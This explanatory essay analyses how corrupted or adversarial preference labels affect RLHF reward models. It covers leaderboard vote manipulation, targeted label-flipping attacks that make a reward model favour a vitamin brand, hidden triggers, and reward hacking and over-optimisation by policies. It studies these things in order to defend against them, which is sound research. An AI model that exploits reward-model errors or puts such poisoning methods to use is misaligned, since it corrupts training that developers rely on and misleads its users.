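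*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested several kinds of manipulation on about 100,000 recorded votes for 55 models. Strategic voting moved models up by as many as 20 places with at most 10,000 added votes. Gains of two or three places took less than 2% of the votes. Models were easiest to move when several others had slightly higher scores.

The reversal formula predicts that last result. If two models are five points apart on the leaderboard's scale, the stronger one should win 50.7% of the votes between them. Adversaries who always voted for the weaker one would need 1.4% of those votes to reverse the order. A low tolerance on a leaderboard therefore reflects how close the models are as much as how strong the attack is.

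In another attack, Fleisig and colleagues added copies of real votes in whichever language best suited the target model. Adding votes on Hungarian prompts moved one model from 33rd place to 18th, and as few as 500 added votes changed some models' ranks. Every vote is sincere, so the corruption rate η is zero, but the attack changes the distribution of prompts, which PAC learning assumes stays the same between training and use.

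A reward model should resist this better than a leaderboard does. A leaderboard gives each model one score, which averages Hungarian with everything else, but a reward model takes the prompt as input and can learn that a response is good in one language and bad in another. If it has enough capacity, honest labels on an overrepresented topic waste money but do little other harm. In other respects the reward model is easier to attack. Someone who wants it to favour a brand of vitamins only has to read the responses, whereas an attacker on a leaderboard has to work out which models wrote the answers. Fleisig and colleagues did this with more than 80% precision for open-weight models but only about 40% to 50% for proprietary ones.

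The leaderboards also provide evidence on whether the number or the fraction of bad labels matters. Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of manipulations needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of honest votes. This fits the theory for questions that honest people also answer, but it is hard to reconcile with the result of Min and colleagues, whose attack needed only hundreds of votes on a dataset about 17 times as large. The target models and the goals differed, so both results may be right.

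### A rate that nobody measures

Much of the theory requires the developer to supply an upper bound on η. The flip-rate correction needs the rate itself, and Trim-K needs the number of flips. Angluin and Laird's method of estimating the rate from the best-fitting rule can't distinguish corruption from honest disagreement.

In practice, the estimate depends on whom the company catches. Supervisors at Scale were advised to run submissions through an AI detector, according to Landymore. Reviewers on OpenAI projects are instructed not to use detectors, because they "are not reliable", and to judge the overall pattern instead, according to an internal document seen by Cox. They look for repeated words, telltale punctuation and very fast work.

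The share of labellers flagged is a poor estimate of α. Suppose 5% of labellers are bad, and reviewers flag 60% of those and 3% of the honest ones. They flag 5.9% of the workforce, which is close to the true figure only by chance. About half of the flagged people are honest, and once everyone flagged is fired, 2.1% of the remaining workforce is still bad.

The rate also changes over time. The 800 spammers arrived together, and Landymore reports that some of those Scale removed returned through a VPN. Khosravi and Huo (2026) prove in *Certified Corruption Budgets* that a cap on corruption per record can't describe such a burst. The cap must be at least one half to allow for a record that is certainly forged, and at that level no statistical test can distinguish a real preference from a forged one.

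Their alternative is to leave the rate unknown and report how much corruption a conclusion could survive. Suppose A beat B in a fraction ½ + δ of n recorded votes. If x of A's wins are forgeries, removing them leaves (½ + δ)n − x wins in n − x records, which is exactly half when

x = 2δn.

If the attacker instead changed x of A's losses to wins, reversing those changes leaves A with half the votes when x = δn. Altering a real vote therefore does twice as much damage as adding a false one, as in the comparison between malicious and nasty noise.

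Khosravi and Huo's certificate comes close to these numbers on long records, after an allowance for chance. It holds no matter how many votes the attacker corrupts or when, even if he watches it update. On 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes, it shows that one clearly better model's lead over another can survive about 2,000 forged votes. When they certified all pairs of models at once, they could not certify GPT-4o above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A few hundred rigged votes were enough to make ordinary confidence intervals certify a false order.

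A developer could do a similar calculation for a topic. If 62% of 5,000 vitamin labels favour the blood test over the brand, that preference could remain the majority despite up to about 1,200 forged labels or 600 altered ones. The calculation doesn't show how a network generalises from the labels, but the developer can do it without guessing about the workforce.

### Carelessness and sabotage

The limits assume an adversary who always does the most harmful thing, but most documented cases don't fit that assumption. Spammers at Scale wanted to be paid without doing the work. People who rent accounts want Western wages. A contractor who lost a job for using AI told Cox that they needed "a little boost" and felt no joy in the work. Working conditions explain some of this. Fortune (2023) quoted contractors for Google's chatbot Bard who earned as little as $14 an hour and worked with minimal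 training under frenzied deadlines.

Only one annotator in these reports admits to sabotage. The contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox that they either chose responses at random or deliberately picked the worst one, and doubted that it made much difference among hundreds of other raters. One admission can't establish how common sabotage is. The reports may also understate it, since a careful saboteur who lies on one topic would rarely be caught and would rarely have a reason to talk to a journalist.

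The limits depend heavily on whether bad labellers are adversarial or just careless. A labeller who clicks at random gives the right answer half the time, so a share α of random clickers multiplies the gap between the correct rule and a bad one by 1 − α. The gap stays positive until everyone clicks at random. With 40% random clickers, the developer needs about 2.8 times as much data as without them, but no amount of data is enough if that 40% are adversaries and the honest labellers err 25% of the time.

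Lazy labellers do not always answer at random, though. Someone who always clicks on the left-hand response is harmless if the software shuffles the order. Someone who always picks the longer response mislabels every pair in which the shorter one is better, and if enough people take the same shortcut, the reward model learns to favour longer responses.

The worst-case assumption is therefore too pessimistic for the average bad labeller. It is still the right standard when someone has a reason to attack and needs to corrupt only a few labels, as with a hidden trigger.

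### When honest labellers disagree

People often disagree about which response is better. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) reported that the labellers who produced the training data for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human preferences, agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Bai and colleagues (2022), who created the HH-RLHF dataset, found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

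The number of adversaries that these agreement rates allow depends on where the disagreement occurs. If each labeller independently chooses the wrong answer with probability h, two labellers agree with probability (1 − h)² + h². If they agree 73% of the time, h is about 16%, and adversaries would need about 40% of the labels to reverse the majority. If they agree 63% of the time, h is about 25%, and adversaries would need about a third of the labels.

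But 73% agreement also arises if people are unanimous on 46% of comparisons and split evenly on the other 54%. In that case, even a tiny adversarial minority decides more than half of the comparisons. The truth is probably somewhere in between, but the developer needs several labels on the same comparisons to find out where, because it can't be worked out from an average agreement rate.

Some of the disagreement reflects differences between people rather than mistakes. A nurse and a salesman may judge the same vitamin advice differently, as may a beginner and an expert. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2024) use the term hidden context for information that affects the preference but that the reward model never sees. They proved that a reward model trained on such data ranks responses by a voting rule called Borda count. Fleisig and colleagues explain that this rule orders candidates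 by their average probability of being preferred to the others. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, point out that developers apply it even when they mean to stay neutral about how to combine preferences.

Suppose a question about vitamins gets three responses. A tells the user to stop taking them, B suggests a blood test and C recommends a brand. Sixty percent of the labellers rank the responses A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. All the labellers are honest, and every pair gets the same number of labels.

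| Response | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 120 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 140 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 40 |

The reward model scores B highest, although 60% of people prefer A to B. If the majority's answer is correct, the model gets this comparison wrong even without any corruption. If the developer removes C from the data, the model scores A highest.

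Anyone who can add responses can change the order of the existing ones. Fleisig and colleagues tested this on a leaderboard, where adding ten copies of a well-chosen rival moved one model from 19th place to 4th. A version of Bradley–Terry that gives more weight to wins by strong models cut the largest gain from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly.

### Is a sincere dissenter corrupt?

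If 55 of 100 labellers prefer the blood test, 40 sincerely prefer the brand and 5 take money to choose the brand, the blood test wins whether the 40 count as honest or corrupt, because the labels are the same. If they count as honest, honest labellers disagree with the majority 42% of the time, the corruption rate is 5%, and its ceiling is about 14%. If they count as corrupt, honest labellers never disagree with the majority, the corruption rate is 45%, and its ceiling is 50%.

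The choice of words matters when the developer cleans the data. No algorithm can separate the five from the forty using the labels alone. A method that discards or reverses the labels of people who disagree with the majority will remove both groups' preferences from the data, and its accuracy against the majority's answers will improve. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk review research that treats disagreement between annotators as information. One finding in that research is that models which keep individual annotators' perspectives can do better on subjective tasks than models trained on majority votes.

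It makes more sense to define corruption by how a label came about. A label is corrupt if the labeller did not report their own judgement under the instructions, whether they acted for money, acted out of malice or pasted in an answer. Sincere dissent then counts as honest disagreement. The drawback is that η depends on people's motives, so a developer can investigate it through payments, logins and interviews but can't calculate it from a table of labels.

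### Labellers who lie to get their way

Some labellers misreport their preferences because they want the finished model to suit them. In the example with three responses, people in the majority could put C above B even though they prefer B. If slightly more than 20% of all labellers did this, B's total would fall below 120 and A would come first. These false labels would bring the reward model into agreement with the majority about A and B.

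*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* studies such labellers, assuming that each has a linear reward function and that the developer wants the language model with the highest average reward across labellers. For one existing training method, it constructs a case in which a single strategic labeller reduces that average almost to zero. This labeller strongly disagrees with everyone else and gains influence by pretending to care about a feature that matters to nobody. With 1,000 labellers, this method's worst-case tolerable α is therefore below 0.1%.

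A method is strategyproof if no labeller can gain by misreporting. The paper proves that in the worst case every such method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average reward. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory to show that a strategyproof method must either follow one fixed labeller or always choose between the same two options. Following one labeller may ignore what everyone else wants, and the two fixed options may be ones that nobody likes.

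The proposed remedy compromises slightly on both goals. It fits a separate reward function to each labeller and takes the median of each weight across labellers. Suppose five labellers' weights on mentioning a brand are 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the last labeller exaggerates theirs to 10. The average rises from 0.2 to 2.12, while the median stays at 0.2. The method also allows for uncertainty in the estimates by scoring each policy under the least favourable plausible weights.

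The paper proves that this makes lying nearly pointless if the available policies can set every feature independently of the others. Real language models probably don't meet that condition, since longer answers tend to be more detailed. The guarantee also needs a lot of data from each person. One term in the error bound grows with k√(d/n), where k is the number of labellers, d is the number of features and n is the number of labels per person. Even with a single feature, and with the other factors set to one, 1,000 labellers would each have to supply a million labels to bring that term down to one. The idea looks more practical for a few large groups of labellers than for many individuals.

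### One AI model as the labeller

AI models can replace most of the human labellers. In *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) had ChatGPT classify 6,183 tweets and news articles. It was about 25 percentage points more accurate than crowdworkers on average, at roughly a thirtieth of the cost. Its labels also matched across repeated runs more often than trained annotators' labels matched each other. Later models are far stronger, which strengthens the case for using them.

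High agreement among labels is weaker evidence of quality when the labels come from one model than when they come from separate people. People who agree have usually responded to something in the text, whereas a model can produce perfectly consistent labels by making the same mistake every time.

Suppose one AI judge supplies 90,000 of the developer's 100,000 labels and 1,000 people supply ten each. If the judge is wrong about vitamins, only one labeller in 1,001 is bad, so α is 0.1%, but 90% of the labels on vitamin questions are false. Collecting more labels from the judge or taking a majority vote among repeated answers will not correct this. The share of bad labellers is uninformative here, and the useful figure is the share of comparisons the judge gets wrong.

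The judge's mistakes most resemble agnostic noise among the standard noise models, because they follow a rule fixed in advance. Let η be the judge's error rate. A reward model that reproduces every verdict of the judge has error η. If it can't reproduce them all, minimum disagreement may choose a rule that differs from the judge on up to η of comparisons, for a total error of up to 2η.

Using several judges helps to the extent that they make different mistakes. If three judges each err independently on 8% of comparisons, their majority vote is wrong on 1.8%. If all three share half of their mistakes, the majority vote is wrong on about 4.5%. Judges trained on similar data, or on each other's outputs, may well share more than half.

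### Which noise model fits which pipeline

No annotation pipeline matches its noise model exactly. For example, nasty classification noise overstates the power of a worker on an open platform, who can choose his tasks but never sees the whole dataset. The limits in the table assume that honest labels are correct unless otherwise noted. They cover only errors on ordinary comparisons, so staying within them does not rule out hidden triggers.

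| Pipeline | What a bad labeller controls | Closest noise model | Tolerable η for target error ε | What to count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor staff with randomly assigned comparisons | The label | Malicious classification noise | Below 1/2, or about 1/3 if honest labellers err 25% of the time | Labels per vendor, manager and shared tool |
| Open crowd whose workers pick their tasks | The label and the topic | Nasty classification noise | Below ε/2 | Labels per person on each topic |
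| Users who rate a deployed assistant | The prompt, the label and how many ratings to give | Malicious noise | Below ε/(1 + ε) | Ratings per user on each topic |
| AI judge | Every label it supplies, with the same errors each time | Agnostic noise | Below ε/2, or up to ε if the reward model reproduces the judge's verdicts | The judge's errors on each topic, checked by people |

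## Does an accurate reward model guarantee a good policy?

An accurate reward model does not guarantee a good policy (a language model treated as a rule for choosing responses). The limits on η concern the error rate ε, which is an average over comparisons like the ones the labellers saw. During training, the policy soon starts to produce responses unlike those in the comparisons. Training pushes it towards whatever scores highest, including responses that score highly by mistake.

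A reward model could rank everything correctly except for one terrible kind of response, which makes up 1% of what the language model writes and gets the top scores. About 2% of random pairs contain exactly one such response, so the error would be about 2%. A second reward model could rank the better half of responses correctly and put the worse half in random order. A quarter of random pairs come entirely from the worse half, and it would get half of those wrong, so its error would be 12.5%.

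A developer with a target error of 10% would accept the first reward model and reject the second, even though the second is almost perfect for picking the best response out of a hundred and the first is nearly useless for that task.

### Picking the best of n

In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score from the reward model. If 1% of responses wrongly get top scores, the chance that the developer keeps one of them is 1 − 0.99^n.

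| Samples per prompt, n | Chance of selecting a terrible response | Divergence from the original policy, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0 |
| 10 | 10% | 1.4 |
| 100 | 63% | 3.6 |
| 405 | 98% | 5.0 |

The last column is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far selection has moved the policy. For best-of-n, it is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n. The reward model is equally accurate in every row.

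An adversary could cause this by corrupting a small share of the labels. Suppose the terrible responses are those that recommend a brand of vitamins. About 2,000 of the developer's 100,000 comparisons pair such a response with another kind, and someone with access to the finished file can flip those labels so that the brand always wins. The corruption rate η is then 2%, and the reward model's error is also about 2%, half the worst case for nasty noise. With 100 samples per prompt, the brand appears in 63% of the selected responses. If the adversary instead controlled a random 2% of all labels, honest labels would still outnumber false ones on those comparisons.

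### Reward over-optimisation

In reward over-optimisation, a policy's reward-model score keeps rising while the true quality of its responses stalls or falls. This happens even without an adversary, because every reward model learned from limited data makes some mistakes.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton tested this in 2022, using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. They trained other reward models on comparisons labelled by the gold model, then optimised policies against these models. The gold reward first rose with the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy and then declined. The researchers also varied the number of comparisons but found no simple rule for its effect.

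*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proposes such a rule. Its gold model has 70 billion parameters, and the reward models trained on the gold model's labels have 0.6 to 4 billion. For each of 128 new prompts, the researchers generated 8,192 responses and tried best-of-n with many values of n. As the number of comparisons M grew from 600 to 300,000, the highest gold reward across these values of n rose roughly in line with √(ln M). For the smallest model, ln M fitted almost as well, but M and √M fitted much worse.

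The theory behind the rule treats responses as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. It limits the gain in true reward to

σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL divergence from the original policy and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The best of m draws is at most about √(2 ln m) standard deviations above the mean, and M comparisons cover at most 2M responses. A policy that moves much further than ln(pM) has nothing more to gain from the data and risks exploiting the reward model's mistakes. The benefit of extra data is small, since 500 times as many comparisons raise √(ln M) by only 40%.

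Random corruption should therefore do little harm at this stage. With 300,000 comparisons, flipping 30% of the labels at random is like discarding 84% of a clean dataset, and it lowers √(ln M) by about 8%. This calculation doesn't apply to an adversary who concentrates false labels on one kind of response.

Other recent measurements also show reward scores diverging from response quality. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compares three reward models by using each to pick the best of up to 405 responses. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model scored its own picks higher than the other two scored theirs, but a separate gold model scored the Bradley–Terry picks lowest.

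Reward models that do well on standard tests can fail badly when someone deliberately searches for their errors. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian et al., 2025) trained a language model to find responses that one reward model scores highly and another scores poorly. The search succeeded more than 80% of the time against three of the top reward models on RewardBench, which had 27 to 340 billion parameters. Some of the high-scoring responses had no punctuation, and others had random text in the middle. Nobody had planted these weaknesses, so clean labels alone would not have prevented them.

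### How much reward corruption can cost the policy

Some theorems bound the policy's loss directly rather than the reward model's accuracy. This loss is the average true reward of a target policy minus that of the learned policy. Trim-K's bound is instead on the learned policy's distance from the policy that clean labels would have produced.

In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2026, first released in 2024), Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues consider an attacker who inspects the whole dataset and alters a fraction of the records. The attacker may change the labels, the features of the responses or both, much as in nasty noise. Their theorems use ε for this fraction, which we have called η so far, rather than for the target error.

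Their method fits a linear reward model, keeps the share 1 − η of comparisons that fit best, and repeats until the fit stops improving. In the harder cases it then collects all reward functions that fit nearly as well and looks for a policy that does well under the least favourable of them. This pessimism keeps the policy from favouring a response just because the data contain too little information about it to rule out a high reward.

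The guarantee depends on coverage, which is how much the developer can learn from the comparisons about the responses that matter. Suppose the features of a response include length and medical caution. If the two responses in every comparison are equally cautious, the developer can't tell from the labels whether a policy that becomes much more or less cautious is better or worse. Uniform coverage means that the comparisons vary in every direction, including every combination of features. A weaker condition requires variation only in the directions where the target policy differs from a reference policy. For example, if the target policy never writes poetry, the data needn't include any.

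Mandal and colleagues prove that with uniform coverage the loss is of order ε^(1−o(1)), nearly proportional to the corrupted fraction ε. Under the weaker condition, the loss is of order ε^(1/4). They also prove a loss of order √ε under a third condition, which is not directly comparable with the second.

Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, improve these rates for an attacker who can change only labels. The loss is then proportional to η with uniform coverage and to √η with the weaker kind. Weng, He and Zhou (2025), in *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment*, assume that the adversary controls a random subset of the labels. Under that assumption, the loss is proportional to η even if the data cover only the target policy well.

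The table gives the values of these rates with all constants set to one.

| Who places the corruption | What it can change | Coverage | Rate | η = 1% | η = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | Labels and responses | Every direction | η^(1−o(1)) | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Adversary | Labels and responses | Target policy | η^(1/4) | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| Adversary | Labels | Every direction | η | 0.01 | 0.05 |
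| Adversary | Labels | Target policy | √η | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Chance | Labels | Target policy | η | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The first row omits the o(1) term, which accounts for a factor of e^√(ln(1/η)). Including that factor raises the values to 0.09 and 0.28. In the second row, cutting corruption from 5% to 1% lowers the loss by only a third, and halving the loss requires cutting corruption by a factor of 16.

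The difference between √η and η comes from where the false labels fall. If 5% of labels are false and chance spreads them evenly, they can shift the preference rate on any kind of comparison by at most 5 percentage points, so the root-mean-square shift is at most 0.05. An adversary who concentrates them can shift the rate by 100 percentage points on 5% of comparisons, which makes the root-mean-square shift √0.05, or about 0.22.

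Coverage determines how much larger the errors can be on the target policy's responses than in the data. Let C be the average, over the target policy's responses, of each response's probability under that policy divided by its probability under the original policy. The average error on those responses is at most √C times the root-mean-square error in the data. A policy that picks the truly best of n samples has C = n²/(2n − 1). For n = 100, C is about 50 and √C is about 7, so a shift of 0.05 in a preference rate could grow to 0.35. For a shift of 0.22, the bound is 1.6, which is useless because a preference rate can't change by more than 1.

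The constants are also large. Weng and colleagues' bound includes a factor of e^(2R), where R is the range of the rewards, and this factor is about 400 if R is three points. For the best-of-100 target with 5% corruption, setting the remaining constants to one gives a bound of about 140 points, although the loss can't exceed three. The factor arises because honest labellers nearly always agree when the reward gap is large, so a small change in the preference rate implies a large change in reward. These theorems show how the loss scales with corruption, but they can't guarantee that an actual reward model will produce a good policy.

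Such factors are easy to miss. Zhou and colleagues found that Mandal and colleagues had omitted one by reversing an inequality in an earlier version of their proof. The 2026 version of the theorem for uniform coverage includes a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the feature vectors. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) extends this kind of analysis to several agents acting together.

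Lower bounds show that part of the loss is unavoidable. When corruption occurs at random, Weng and colleagues argue from earlier results on simpler problems that no method can improve on a loss proportional to η, except in the coverage factor. When an adversary chooses where to place the corruption and coverage is weak, Zhou and colleagues report a gap between their upper bound of √η and a known lower bound proportional to η, so a better method may exist.

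### When labellers also randomise their answers

Some developers protect labellers' privacy by having each person's device flip their answer with a known probability f. The developer then applies the flip-rate correction, which multiplies the labels' deviation from 50/50 by 1/(1 − 2f), or by 2 when f = 25%.

Zhou and colleagues show that an adversary does more damage by corrupting labels after the devices randomise them than before. The correction for randomisation then also multiplies the effect of the false labels, which doubles the corruption term in the loss at f = 25%. Privacy doesn't increase that term if the corruption comes first. A bad-faith labeller who controls his own device can skip the randomisation and send the label he wants, so a developer should plan for the worse case.

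In a test with GPT-2 large, the trained model had a win rate of 64% against its starting point when corruption came before randomisation, and 59% when it came afterwards. The flip rate was 38% and the corruption rate was 10%. The test is weak evidence on its own because the dataset had only 1,697 comparisons and each win rate had a standard deviation of nearly three points over five runs.

*Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) proves a lower bound for private labels and concludes that the data must still cover the optimal policy.

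### Penalties for leaving the reference policy

The most common safeguard is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, usually the language model before reinforcement learning. Training maximises the average score minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy. The optimal policy gives each response its reference probability times e^(score/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one.

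Suppose again that 1% of responses are terrible, and that the reward model scores them three points above all the others. With β = 1, the best policy produces a terrible response 17% of the time, and with β = 0.5, 80% of the time. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) uses a β of 0.005 in its experiments. At that setting, the best policy would almost always produce a terrible response, though training can stop long before reaching that policy.

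The penalty works best against mistakes on responses that the reference policy almost never produces. If the terrible responses had a reference probability of one in a billion, the policy with β = 0.5 would still almost never produce them. But the penalty also limits good responses that are rare under the reference policy. In image generation, *iADD* (2026) found that a KL penalty made the model exploit reward errors less but did not perform as well as the paper's own method, which worked without one.

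The KL penalty depends on the logarithm of how much likelier a response has become, so a hundredfold increase counts as only 4.6. *SquareχPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) strengthens the penalty by adding a term that grows with the increase itself, so that the same increase counts as 100 in that term. It also replaces the logarithmic loss with the squared difference between the predicted probability and the label, which never exceeds 1 and so limits the influence of a false label. Weng and colleagues use this method for their offline bound and leave open whether the logarithmic loss can have a similar guarantee.

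Corruption also changes how strongly a given β restrains the policy. If random flips halve every score gap, the best policy changes as it would if β doubled. The ranking stays the same, so best-of-n selects the same responses, but reinforcement learning improves the policy less. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that, in the extreme case, even a perfectly accurate reward model can make training arbitrarily slow because its scores for the policy's responses barely differ.

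### Ensembles of reward models

A developer can train several reward models and use their average score, or subtract a penalty when they disagree. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues cite several studies in which ensembles slowed over-optimisation without preventing it. In their own test, disagreement between two reward models was almost unrelated to the quality of ordinary responses (a correlation of −0.05), but the correlation was −0.70 for the responses their search had found. Disagreement therefore helps detect strange responses but may only add noise to the scores of normal ones.

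They added about a thousand of the strange responses to the training data per round, each paired with an ordinary response and labelled as the loser. After two rounds their search no longer found new failures. Reinforcement learning could then run for three times as many steps before over-optimisation set in.

Ensembles offer less protection against corrupted labels. If every reward model learns from the same false labels about vitamins, they will all score the wrong answer highly. It helps to divide the data by account, train a separate model on each part and use the median score. With ten parts, three adversarial accounts can corrupt at most three models, so the median stays within the range of scores from the uncorrupted models. The median also gives each response a single score, so it can't produce cycles as a majority vote over comparisons can. But each model learns from only a tenth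 of the data, and someone who controls 40 accounts will probably have at least one in every part.

### Fresh labels on the policy's own responses

New labels can correct mistakes in cases that the original dataset rarely covered. In the best-of-100 example, only about 20 of 1,000 random comparisons involve a terrible response. If the developer instead compares 1,000 selected responses with ordinary ones, about 630 of the comparisons do. Honest labellers will quickly reveal the problem, unless the policy misbehaves only on a trigger that never appears in the prompts.

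But collecting new labels also gives an adversary another chance to lie. Weng and colleagues prove a bound for a policy that collects new labels over T rounds. The part of the loss due to limited data shrinks roughly as 1/√T, but a part proportional to η remains because every round uses the same partly corrupt crowd. The bound holds even if the adversary adapts its lies to earlier rounds, as long as the labels it controls are chosen at random.

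The last condition fails when users rate a deployed assistant, because they choose which responses to rate. An adversary can wait until the policy recommends the brand and then rate that response highly. If 950 honest users rate one such response each and 50 adversarial users rate 20 each, the adversaries supply 1,000 of the 1,950 ratings.

Labels from trusted staff avoid this problem but cost more. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* concludes that frequent audits against a gold reward reduce the gap between the reward model's scores and true quality. Its experiments audit 10% of the training samples, or about 31,000 responses over 600 steps. A gold model can score that many with little compute, but people would need weeks.
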